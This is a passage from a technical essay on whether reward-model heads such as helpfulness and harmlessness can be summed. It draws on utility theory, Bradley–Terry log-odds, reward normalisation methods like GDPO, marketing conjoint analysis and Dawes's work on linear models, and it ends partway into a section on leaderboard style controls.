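The axioms so far are ordinal and concern only which answer is better. A cardinal scale also gives meaning to the size of differences. Picking the best of several finished answers requires only the order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, therefore argue that a reward model need only be right up to an increasing transformation of the true reward.

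That is correct for picking the best answer, but policy training also uses the size of the reward, because the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then normalizes. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equally often, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The ideal policy gives them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Squaring the rewards to 0, 1 and 4 keeps their order but changes the shares to 2%, 5% and 94%. Choosing another β can't reproduce the new shares from the old rewards, because β scales both gaps between rewards equally, while squaring makes the upper gap three times as large as the lower one.

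With several heads, the choice of scale matters for a second reason, because transforming one head can change which answer has the highest total. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) therefore treats the transformation as a deliberate choice and proposes a log-sigmoid one. *InfAlign* (2024) describes a calibrated reward, which is roughly the share of the reference policy's answers that a given answer beats, and which stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the raw reward. This removes the arbitrary scale of a single head, but adding two calibrated heads would introduce the assumption that moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile is worth as much as moving from the 90th to the 100th.

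How much each head's scale matters becomes clearer from what training on a sum does to the policy. Suppose one trained a separate policy πᵢ on each head, with the same reference and the same β. Since each head multiplies the odds by its own factor, the ideal policy for the weighted sum would be

$$\pi_{\text{sum}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i}$$

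*PoEM* (2026) uses this identity and existing policies to predict the outcome of training on a new mix of rewards. Each factor is the tilt that one head gives the policy, and doubling all of a head's scores squares its factor. The identity requires each policy to be exactly optimal for its own reward. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the product can differ from the optimum for the sum when the policies are only approximately optimal.

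### Equal shifts in log-odds

The Bradley–Terry model ties these magnitudes to something observable, namely how often people choose one answer over another. Suppose the reward is a sum, f(a) + g(x), and compare two answers that differ in helpfulness but have the same harmlessness x. Under the model, the log-odds that people prefer a to b are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \big[f(a) + g(x)\big] - \big[f(b) + g(x)\big] = f(a) - f(b)$$

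The harmlessness term cancels, so the same step in helpfulness must shift the log-odds by the same amount at every level of harmlessness. This condition, log-odds additivity, is also sufficient for r to be additive. If the log-odds of a over a fixed level of helpfulness b₀ are the same number d(a) at every level of harmlessness x, then r(a,x) = r(b₀,x) + d(a), a sum of one term for each attribute.

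Independence only requires the more helpful answer to win at every level. Consider these invented figures:

| Harmlessness of both answers | Share who prefer the more helpful one | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 1.39 |
| Borderline | 55% | 0.20 |

The order is stable, so if people also prefer safe answers to borderline ones at both levels of helpfulness, some sum reproduces the ranking of all four answers, but no sum reproduces the percentages. If half the comparisons are of each kind, the best-fitting sum predicts 67.5% for both. With β at 0.5, a policy trained on the true log-odds would multiply the odds of the more helpful answer by 16 when both answers are safe and by 1.5 when both are borderline. A policy trained on the sum would multiply them by 4.3 either way, which is too little when helpfulness is harmless and nearly three times too much when it is risky.

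An increasing transformation could make the two reward gaps equal, but the Bradley–Terry formula would no longer give 80% and 55% when applied to the transformed reward. In this sense, log-odds additivity is strictly stronger than having an additive representation.

A change in log-odds may not reflect a change in value. According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a fixed true reward, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between an annotator's biases for two answers follows a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. If annotators disagree more about borderline answers, their choices will move towards 50% even if the extra helpfulness is worth just as much. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one would not solve this, because equal differences in reward would still produce equal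 percentages as long as the spread is the same for all pairs.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds as a difference in value times a multiplier that can vary from pair to pair. In the example above, a multiplier of 1 for safe pairs and 0.145 for borderline pairs would explain the percentages without any interaction in value. The paper also shows that uneven multipliers can make the ranking wrong. Suppose the log-odds favour A over B by a small number ε, A over C by ε, and B over C by 5ε. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives A a reward of about 2.7ε, B about 3.3ε and C zero, so it ranks B first even though a majority prefers A in each comparison that includes it.

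Even without these complications, log-odds may not measure how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same reward, although the medical correction matters far more. The paper's main theorem is that no algorithm that uses only which answer won each comparison can always find the best available model. Training improves answers to some prompts at the expense of others, and a record of wins and losses does not show which trade-offs are worthwhile.

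Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a squared error 56% smaller than that of a model trained only on the choices. Some of this advantage is expected, because only the first model was trained on the kind of data used in the test. Still, the result suggests that stated amounts contain information about importance that the Bradley–Terry fit does not recover.

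### Averages over uncertain answers

The choice of scale matters because training maximises an average. A policy gives different answers on different occasions, so choosing between policies means choosing between gambles over answers. Utility theory represents preferences over such gambles by the expected value of a utility u. This utility is unique up to a shift and a change of unit, so we can't replace it with its logarithm or its square.

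Adding attribute utilities under uncertainty requires a further condition, which Peter Fishburn stated in 1965 in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. Consider two policies:

- One gives answers that are high on both attributes half the time and low on both the other half.
- The other gives answers high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness half the time, and the reverse the other half.

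Under both policies, each attribute is high exactly half the time. Only the combinations differ. Additive independence requires people to be indifferent between the two policies, whatever the levels:

$$\tfrac12 u(\text{high},\text{high}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{low},\text{low}) = \tfrac12 u(\text{high},\text{low}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{low},\text{high})$$

Rearranging the equation shows that the gain in utility from higher helpfulness must be the same at both levels of harmlessness, which is why this gives a sum. Fishburn's result holds for any kind of attribute, even if utility is not continuous. But people have good reason to violate the condition, because a dangerous answer does more damage if it is helpful enough to follow. Many would therefore choose the policy that never gives an answer that is both helpful and dangerous.

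Independence has several meanings in this literature. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* traces the independence condition for decisions under risk to work by Jacob Marschak, John Nash and others around 1950, and treats the conjoint kind separately. The condition for risk helps justify maximising expected utility, but it does not determine whether that utility is a sum over attributes.

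An example in *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) shows that the order of outcomes doesn't settle whether the raw scores can be added. Being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. A sum reproduces this order if health counts for 2 and wealth for 1. Suppose one gamble gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter, and another gives a probability of one half to having both and one half to having neither. Health and wealth each have a probability of one half in both gambles, but the expected utility is 2 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the person prefers health and wealth to come together.

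For policy training, the awkward consequence is that every average score can rise while the average value falls. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give a case in which utility is the product of two scores. Here it is with helpfulness and harmlessness as the attributes:

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Utility | How often policy P gives it | How often policy Q gives it |
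|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/2 |

Policy P averages 1/2 on each attribute and policy Q averages 5/12, so any weighted sum favours P. But every answer from P has zero utility, while Q has an expected utility of 1/18. A developer who moved from Q to P would see both heads' averages rise while expected utility fell. Ha and Haddawy prove that a policy that is better on each attribute is always better overall if utility is additive. The same holds for a much wider class of utilities if the attributes vary independently under both policies, which is a strong assumption for helpfulness and harmlessness.

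That wider class comes from a weaker condition, utility independence. It requires only that preferences over gambles on one attribute do not change with the fixed level of the others. In Bacchus and Grove's example it holds, because the person always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of health, whether rich or poor. If every single attribute meets the condition, utility has the multilinear form, which for two attributes is

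$$u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + k_{12}u_1u_2$$

Each attribute utility and the total run from 0 to 1 here. Dividing the health and wealth figures by 5 gives k₁ = 0.4, k₂ = 0.2 and k₁₂ = 0.4, so two fifths of the top utility comes from having both. With more attributes, the form has one constant for every non-empty subset of them, which would be 524,287 constants for ArmoRM's 19 heads.

If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, far fewer constants are enough. Utility is then either additive or multiplicative:

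$$1 + ku = \prod_i (1 + k\,k_i\,u_i)$$

A single constant, k, describes all the interactions. It is positive if people like good levels to come together, and negative if they would rather have one good level for certain than gamble on both or neither. In the health and wealth example, k = 5, since 1 + 5 = (1 + 5 × 0.4)(1 + 5 × 0.2).

If utility is multiplicative, adding the logarithms of the scores ranks single answers correctly but can misrank policies. Suppose value is the product of two scores. One policy always gives (4,4), worth 16, and another gives (1,1) or (6,6) with equal chances, worth 18.5 on average. The average sum of logarithms is 2.77 for the steady policy and 1.79 for the variable one, so training with that sum as the reward would favour the policy with the lower expected value.

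### When equal weights do not count equally

Rubrics let researchers study the scales of raw scores separately from the question of additivity. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define the true rank of an answer by the number of criteria it meets. True value is then a sum by definition, so any error must come from the scores. Each score is the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" from a judge model asked whether an answer meets a criterion.

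For criterion k, let Yₖ be 1 if an answer really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward gain, Δₖ, is the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't.

If a judge is decisive about one criterion and hesitant about another, the two criteria have different gains and therefore different influence on the total. A criterion with weight wₖ and gain Δₖ effectively counts with weight wₖΔₖ. For Mistral-7B, a small judge model, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

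Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two answers i and j exactly into three parts. With K criteria of equal weight, an average gain of Δ̄, and Sᵢ for the number of criteria that answer i meets,

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

The first term is what the reward difference would be if all gains were equal and the judge made no other errors. The next term is the effect of unequal gains, and the ε terms are the remainder of each score.

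In an invented rubric with gains of 30, 10 and 10, answer i meets the last two criteria and answer j meets only the first. Ignoring the ε terms, the count of criteria favours i by 5.6, but the imbalance in gains favours j by 8.9, so j wins by 3.3 despite being the worse answer. If i had met the first criterion and one other, and j only the remaining one, the imbalance would have widened i's correct lead. On PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every criterion, the scores from Mistral-7B ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

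Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, equalising the gains, and it made the ranking worse. They used the true labels to shift and rescale each criterion's scores so that answers failing the criterion averaged 0 and answers meeting it averaged 1. With Mistral-7B's scores, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14%, and on a second dataset, whose labels came from a model-based review, from 36.99% to 21.95%.

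The reason is that dividing a score by its gain also divides its error term, ε. Suppose the typical error is 3 on every criterion. After rescaling, it is 0.1 on a criterion whose gain was 30, but 1.5 on one whose gain was 2. A small gain often means that the judge's scores barely distinguish answers that meet the criterion from those that don't, so unequal gains partly limit the influence of unreliable scores. Some of the damage may also come from how Fan and colleagues estimated the gains. They did so separately within each small group of answers, where a gain can be close to zero by chance. With fixed reward heads, the gains could be estimated from far more data.

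Limiting extreme scores did help. Fan and colleagues clipped all the scores in a group to a common interval, estimated from the scores alone, which raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22% for Mistral-7B. They also trained one policy on the raw sum and another on the clipped sum. On WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100, the policy's score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw sum and to 52.2 with the clipped sum. Both runs used the same criteria and weights.

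### What normalising each reward can fix

True labels are rarely available during training, so developers normalise using the scores themselves. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first, then standardises the total. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that a high-variance component can then dominate the total, even if the weights are intended to give the others substantial influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes an earlier method that normalises the objectives to prevent this.

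Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, at NVIDIA, standardise each reward within the group of answers to a prompt before adding:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i A_i$$

GDPO then normalises the totals across the whole batch. Shifting a head's scores or multiplying them by a positive number no longer changes the result. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also uses this identity. GDPO therefore solves the problem of arbitrary units, such as rating points in one head and log-odds in another.

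GDPO also preserves differences that GRPO erases. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers to a prompt, one of which receives neither reward. If the other answer receives one reward, GRPO gives the two answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer receives both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, because the standard deviation it divides by also doubles. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

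GDPO usually outperformed GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, and its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its answers were in the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Another small model, trained on mathematics with a length limit, solved 29.4% of AIME competition problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the limit less often with GDPO. These gains show that the normalisation method matters, but not that the resulting sum matches anyone's preferences.

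Standardising changes only the zero and the unit of a scale, so it cannot make a nonlinear scale linear. In a group with the scores (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9), where value is again the product, the balanced answer is the best. It still ranks last after each attribute is standardised, with a total of −0.40 compared with 0.20 for each of the other two.

The unit also changes from prompt to prompt. If the harmlessness scores of two answers are 0.90 and 0.91, GDPO gives that gap the same weight as a gap between 0.10 and 0.90 on another prompt. So how much helpfulness it takes to make up for harm depends on how much the sampled answers happen to vary. When they hardly differ in harmlessness, the normalised score may be mostly noise, much as when Fan and colleagues divided by a small gain.

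Normalising also does not make the weights behave as intended. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of AIME answers over the limit never changed by much more than one percentage point. Staying short was much easier than being correct, so the model learned it first whatever the weight. Giving credit for length only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

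Before normalisation, the two rewards in that scheme add up to c(1 + ℓ), where c is 1 for a correct answer and ℓ is 1 for a short one. This product is zero for every wrong answer, so length matters only for correct ones. No choice of scales could therefore turn it into a sum of separate scores for correctness and length. With this reward, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of answers over the limit, as expected.

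## What did marketing research learn from additive models of choice?

Market researchers have used sums of attribute values to predict purchases since the early 1970s, usually without first checking whether the attributes interact. According to Sawtooth Software, which makes programs for such studies, the marketing professor Paul Green recognised shortly before 1970 that Luce and Tukey's theory might help explain how buyers make complex decisions. He and Vithala Rao published "Conjoint Measurement for Quantifying Judgmental Data" in 1971. More than 130 publications had cited the paper by the time Green (1986) looked back on it in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

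Marketing researchers took up a different task from conjoint measurement, called conjoint analysis. Conjoint measurement tests whether additive scales exist, whereas conjoint analysis usually assumes that they do and estimates them. Green and V. Srinivasan reviewed the field in 1978 and again in 1990. Their second review, *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, defines conjoint analysis as any method that estimates the structure of a consumer's preferences from overall evaluations of alternatives with prespecified attribute levels. This definition requires no test of additivity. Green and Srinivasan cared about prediction, and they had argued in 1978 that an additive model was likely to predict well even if people decide in more complicated ways. Companies adopted the method and were running about 400 commercial studies a year by the early 1980s.

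Conjoint analysis estimates a value for each attribute level from people's overall judgements, so the values share a unit. Reward heads instead produce separate scores, which developers then have to weight. The closest marketing equivalent is the "self-explicated" method, in which people rate how desirable each level is and how important each attribute is, and the researcher multiplies the two ratings. *Preference Measurement*, a textbook chapter, describes this method as cheap but prone to inflated ratings, because people tend to call everything important.

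### Part-worths from four ratings

A part-worth is the value that an attribute level adds to the whole product. Suppose a company plans to sell bottled iced tea, which can be sweet or unsweetened, have lemon or be plain, and cost €2 or €3. That makes eight possible teas. Anna tries four of them and rates them from 0 to 10:

| Tea | Anna's rating |
|---|---|
| Sweet, lemon, €2 | 9 |
| Sweet, plain, €3 | 4 |
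| Unsweetened, lemon, €3 | 2 |
| Unsweetened, plain, €2 | 5 |

The two sweet teas average 6.5 and the two unsweetened ones 3.5, so sugar adds 3 points. In the same way, lemon adds 1 point and the lower price adds 4. The best tea scores 9, so the least attractive one, unsweetened and plain at €3, must be worth 9 − 3 − 1 − 4 = 1 point.

These numbers can be used to predict Anna's choices between teas she has never tried. A sweet lemon tea at €3 gets 5 points and an unsweetened lemon tea at €2 gets 6, so the prediction is that she will buy the cheaper one. The numbers can also be used to put a price on each attribute. Sugar is worth 3 points to Anna and a saving of €1 is worth 4, so sugar is worth 75 cents to her.

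Many studies now ask people to choose between products instead of rating them, and fit the part-worths with the logit formula:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_l e^{U_l}}$$

U is a product's total, and the sum runs over all the products on offer. With two products, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models.

The estimates also depend on how researchers set up the study. Green and Srinivasan report that the relative importance of price rose by seven percentage points when researchers added two intermediate prices to the original three, even though the highest and lowest prices stayed the same.

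### What the untested half can hide

Ben gives the same four ratings as Anna, but for different reasons. To Ben, lemon improves a sweet tea by 4 points and spoils an unsweetened one by 2, and saving €1 is worth only 1 point. The company would estimate the same part-worths for both people and make wrong predictions for Ben about every tea it left out:

| Tea not tried | Predicted by the sum | Ben's actual rating |
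|---|---|---|
| Sweet, lemon, €3 | 5 | 8 |
| Sweet, plain, €2 | 8 | 5 |
| Unsweetened, lemon, €2 | 6 | 3 |
| Unsweetened, plain, €3 | 1 | 4 |

When Ben is offered the two lemon teas, he buys the sweet one at €3, even though the cheaper one has the higher sum. The company also underestimates what Ben would pay for sugar. Sugar adds 3 points on average, which the company values at 75 cents but is worth €3 to Ben.

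To see why the ratings can't separate Anna from Ben, write s, l and p for sugar, lemon and the lower price, each +1 if present and −1 if not. A model that allows sugar and lemon to interact is

$$U = m + a\,s + b\,l + c\,p + d\,s\,l$$

In all four teas that Anna and Ben tried, p equals s times l, so the last two terms merge into (c + d)p and the ratings determine only the sum of c and d. That sum is 2 for both people, although c is 2 and d is 0 for Anna, while c is 0.5 and d is 1.5 for Ben. Statisticians call this aliasing. It affects every main effect in this half-fraction, a design that uses half of all the combinations. Sugar's effect is mixed with the interaction of lemon and price, and lemon's with the interaction of sugar and price. Having more people rate the same four teas would make the estimate of c + d more precise but would not separate c from d.

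Ratings of all eight teas would separate the effects, but full designs soon become too large. Green and Srinivasan report that the average commercial study used 16 profiles with eight attributes at three levels each, out of 6,561 possible profiles. Even without interactions, the part-worth model has 17 unknowns, one more than the number of ratings, so no ratings are left over to test the model's fit.

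*Preference Measurement* gives two remedies for a suspected interaction. Researchers can merge the two attributes into one, with levels such as "sweet with lemon" and "sweet and plain". Or they can add enough profiles to estimate the interaction. Frank Carmone and Green showed in 1981 how "compromise" designs can measure a few selected interactions without testing every combination.

Researchers have to decide in advance which interactions to look for. Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood concluded in 2005 that all the designs they studied gave unbiased estimates of what people would pay, and that random designs and those that allowed for interactions gave more precise estimates. Carson, Louviere and Wasi replied in 2009 that much depends on what analysts are willing to assume about how people choose. A main-effects design works well if there are no interactions, but it can't show whether there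 are any.

### When interaction terms improve predictions

*An Interaction Model of Consumer Utility* (Green and Devita, 1976) added interactions between pairs of attributes to the additive model and applied the method to preferences for food menus, using data collected in two stages. Green and Srinivasan also expect interactions to matter for drinks, personal care products, styling and aesthetic features. Interactions seem to matter less elsewhere. According to *Attribute Interactions*, a page in Sawtooth Software's manual, main effects account for the vast majority of the variance to be explained in choice data, though interaction terms sometimes improve predictions.

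Often they make predictions worse. Green and Srinivasan cite comparisons from 1984 in which the model with interactions frequently predicted less accurately than the one without. That doesn't mean the interactions were absent. Every extra term has to be estimated from a few noisy ratings, and the added noise can outweigh the added realism. Green and Srinivasan give a formula for the expected squared error of a model m on new profiles, as a fraction of the variance in the ratings:

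$$E_m = (R_g^2 - R_m^2) + (1 - R_g^2)\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Here R² is the share of variance a model explains, adjusted for its number of parameters, and g is the most general model under consideration. Model m has k parameters, and n is the number of profiles rated. The first term measures the error from leaving something out of the model, and the second grows with the number of parameters.

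With few ratings, an additive model can predict better than a model with interactions, even when the interactions are real. Suppose there are four attributes with two levels each, and the model with all six pairwise interactions explains 80% of the variance while the additive model explains 75%. With 16 ratings, the expected error is 0.31 for the additive model and 0.34 for the interaction model. With 64 ratings, the errors are 0.27 and 0.23, so the interaction model predicts better.

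Reward-model developers have far more data than a market researcher with 16 ratings per person. With the 21,362 rated answers in HelpSteer2, the same formula would give a penalty of less than 0.0001 for six extra terms. The loss of predictive accuracy that extra terms can cause in small samples therefore gives developers little reason to leave interactions out.

The best model also depends on what is being predicted. *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models* (1986) shows analytically that simpler models often predict an individual's preferences better, even when a more complex model is true. It then shows that the true model is much more likely to be the better predictor of market shares. This is plausibly because estimation errors partly cancel across many people, while an error in the model's form repeats from person to person. A reward model trained on many annotators and used for millions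 of answers resembles the market-share case more than the individual one.

Pooling people's choices can create interactions that no individual's preferences contain. Suppose half of all car buyers value a sports car 2 points above a van and red 1 point above white, while the other half have the opposite tastes. Each buyer's preferences are additive. If all of them choose among the four cars by the logit formula, red outsells white about two to one among sports cars, and the ratio is reversed among vans. Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio* manual notes that additive models can reproduce such patterns when they come from differences between groups. An interaction in pooled annotations may likewise come from disagreement between annotators.

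### Why crude sums predict so well

The best case for adding scores without checking the axioms comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes defended sums whose weights nobody has optimised. He drew on five studies that he and Bernard Corrigan had compared in 1974. In each, people predicted something from a few numbers, such as a student's grades from test scores and peer ratings. Dawes and Corrigan standardised the same numbers and added them using weights whose signs made sense but whose sizes were random, drawing 10,000 sets of weights per study. They also tried equal weights.

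| Correlation with the true outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

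Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat fitted regression weights in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at and which direction is better, but bad at combining the information. Regression needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones.

Weights matter little because differently weighted sums of the same variables tend to correlate highly. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate at 0.80 even if X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.94, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, the two sums correlate at 0.99. For answers like those in that dataset, arguing over how to weight the helpfulness and correctness heads would be mostly a waste of time.

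The ellipses are more surprising because their values came entirely from interactions. The experimenters, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, gave each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i is its size, j its eccentricity and k its greyness. A plain sum of i, j and k still correlated at 0.97 with that value. To see why, suppose each dimension takes the values 1 to 5 equally often and independently, with mean 3. Raising i by one point then adds j + k to the value, which is always positive and averages 6. A sum captures that average effect and misses only the variation around it, which is 5% of the variance.

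Yet no additive representation of this formula exists. With greyness at 1, an ellipse with size 1 and eccentricity 5 has a value of 11, as does one with size 2 and eccentricity 3. With greyness at 2, the first has a value of 17 and the second 16. This change from a tie to a difference violates joint independence, so no rescaling of the dimensions makes a sum rank all the ellipses correctly. The correlation can be 0.97 even when the axioms fail, and a developer who cares only about average accuracy on such cases could reasonably ignore the failure.

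Another of Dawes's arguments applies to reward models, since they too are models of judges. A weighted sum fitted to a person's predictions usually predicts the outcome better than the person does. This held for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis. The usual explanation is that the sum applies the person's policy without the person's lapses. Some violations of additivity in annotators' judgements may also be lapses, which a sum would smooth out. But Dawes could check predictions against a diagnosis or a grade. With helpfulness or style, there is usually no such outcome, so it is much harder to tell an annotator's lapse from a real interaction.

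The argument still needs some of the axioms. Dawes claims robustness only where variables are "conditionally monotone", meaning that higher values predict better outcomes whatever the other variables are, and points out that this includes independence. Dawes states in an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, that the linear models ignore non-monotone interactions. One such interaction occurs when detail improves a recipe but worsens instructions for a poison. A sum fitted to the four ranks in that example gives detail a weight of exactly zero, because its good and bad effects cancel.

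### From predicting cases to picking the best one

A critic had objected that correlation is the wrong measure for decisions. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, and that correlation reflects ranks well. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, had already explained why this reply is not enough. An option that is worse than another on every attribute loses under any positive weights, so the weights matter only for choosing among the rest. Among those, an option that is better on one attribute tends to be worse on another, so the attributes correlate negatively. Different weighted sums may then disagree. If X and Y correlate at −0.8, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is zero.

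McClelland calculates the loss from using the wrong weights when the options lie on a quarter circle, where x² + y² = 1. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), with a value of 0.79. Choosing with equal weights leads to (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71, a loss of 10%. Reversing the weights leads to (0.32, 0.95), a loss of 40%. Across all the options on the curve, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variance in true value. Rough weights can still be good enough if their order is right, since any first weight between 0.6 and 0.9 gives at least 95% of the possible value.

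Dawes and McClelland both discuss how the Denver police decided which bullets to use. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and ballistics experts how each bullet performed, then gave the goals equal weight because the policymakers couldn't agree on any other weights. The resulting bullet stopped attackers more effectively than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury. The city council accepted it, and Dawes presents the case as a success for simple addition.

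McClelland reanalysed the data on 80 bullets, using stopping power and low risk of death as the two attributes. The attributes correlated at −0.98, and only three bullets could be the best choice, whatever the weights. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best bullet under equal weights scores 0.28 on stopping power and 0.86 on low risk of death. If stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, the best choice would have been the bullet that scored 1 on stopping power and 0 on low risk of death, and the bullet chosen with equal weights would have had only 65% of its value. Both accounts can be right, since the chosen bullet improved on the old one whatever the weights but could still fall far short of the best.

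Market researchers met the same problem in the 1980s. Eric Johnson, Robert Meyer and Sanjoy Ghose suggested that additive models may predict poorly when attributes correlate negatively and people don't let strengths make up for weaknesses. Green and Srinivasan answered that the average correlation among t attributes can't fall below −1/(t − 1). With six attributes the limit is −0.2, which they considered close enough to zero. McClelland had used the same limit to argue the opposite. At the limit, every option's standardised attributes add up to the same total, so an equally weighted sum can't distinguish the options. With eight attributes, if the average correlation is −0.11, an equally weighted sum can share as little as 3% of its variance with the true values. McClelland's argument is stronger, because a small average correlation doesn't make the total informative.

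One experiment is somewhat reassuring for users of additive models. In *Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations*, Green, Helsen and Shandler (1988) had 120 business students rate 32 student apartments each. One group saw apartments whose attributes, including rent, varied independently. For the other two groups, rent rose with quality, and in one of these groups no apartment beat another on every attribute apart from rent. All the students then ranked and rated 16 new apartments that met both conditions. The part-worths from the first group predicted the new ratings with an average correlation of 0.56, against 0.43 for each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant.

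The unrealistic mix of apartments thus did no detectable harm. But all three groups' models were additive, so the experiment compared ways of collecting data and did not test additive models against interactive ones. Even the first group's model picked the student's favourite from a set of four only about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing.

All these researchers worked with options that already existed or that they had designed. A language model in training produces new options, and it produces more of whatever raises the sum. The sum was an excellent guide to value for ellipses with dimensions between 1 and 5, but it could mislead if a policy pushed one dimension far beyond that range. An ellipse at (20, 1, 1) has a sum of 22 and a value of 41, while one at (7, 7, 7) has a sum of 21 and a value of 147. The penalty for moving away from the reference model can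 slow the drift towards such cases, but the reward still ranks the first ellipse higher.

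## Do judgements of AI answers show interactions between attributes?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people's judgements of AI answers contain interactions between attributes. The evidence on model judges and reward models is only a little better. Some studies collected data that could show interactions, but then averaged the data in a way that hid them.

### What would count as evidence

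To find an interaction, one has to measure the effect of one attribute at two or more fixed levels of another. If a and b are levels of one attribute and x and y levels of the other, the quantity to look at is

$$I = \big[r(a,x) - r(b,x)\big] - \big[r(a,y) - r(b,y)\big]$$

If the reward r is a sum, the two brackets are equal and I is zero. For human choices, each bracket is the log-odds that people prefer a to b when both answers have the same level of the other attribute, so checking whether I is zero tests whether the log-odds are additive. Rescaling the reward may remove the interaction if the brackets differ only in size, but not if they have opposite signs.

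Correlated scores are not evidence of an interaction. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2 because helpful answers tend to be correct, but that doesn't show how people value the combination. Correlation can also make an interaction appear where there is none. Suppose value is a curved function of correctness alone. If the scores are standardised, normally distributed and correlated at 0.94, the product of helpfulness and correctness explains 94% of the variance in the square of correctness. A regression that includes the product but leaves out the square will therefore show a strong interaction.

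Conflict between objectives during training is not evidence that attributes interact in people's judgements. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes objectives that are at odds with each other and make training inefficient. But suppose a model can only write answers whose helpfulness and harmlessness add up to at most 1. At that limit, any gain in one requires an equal loss in the other. This conflict comes from the limit on what the model can write, and it would occur even if people valued answers by exactly the sum of the two.

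### Human judges

The largest collections of human judgements come from leaderboards on which users compare the answers of two models and vote. Because users may favour a model for its formatting, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, added four style features to its Bradley–Terry regression: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. In essence, the log-odds that A beats B become

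$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(z_{kA} - z_{kB})$$

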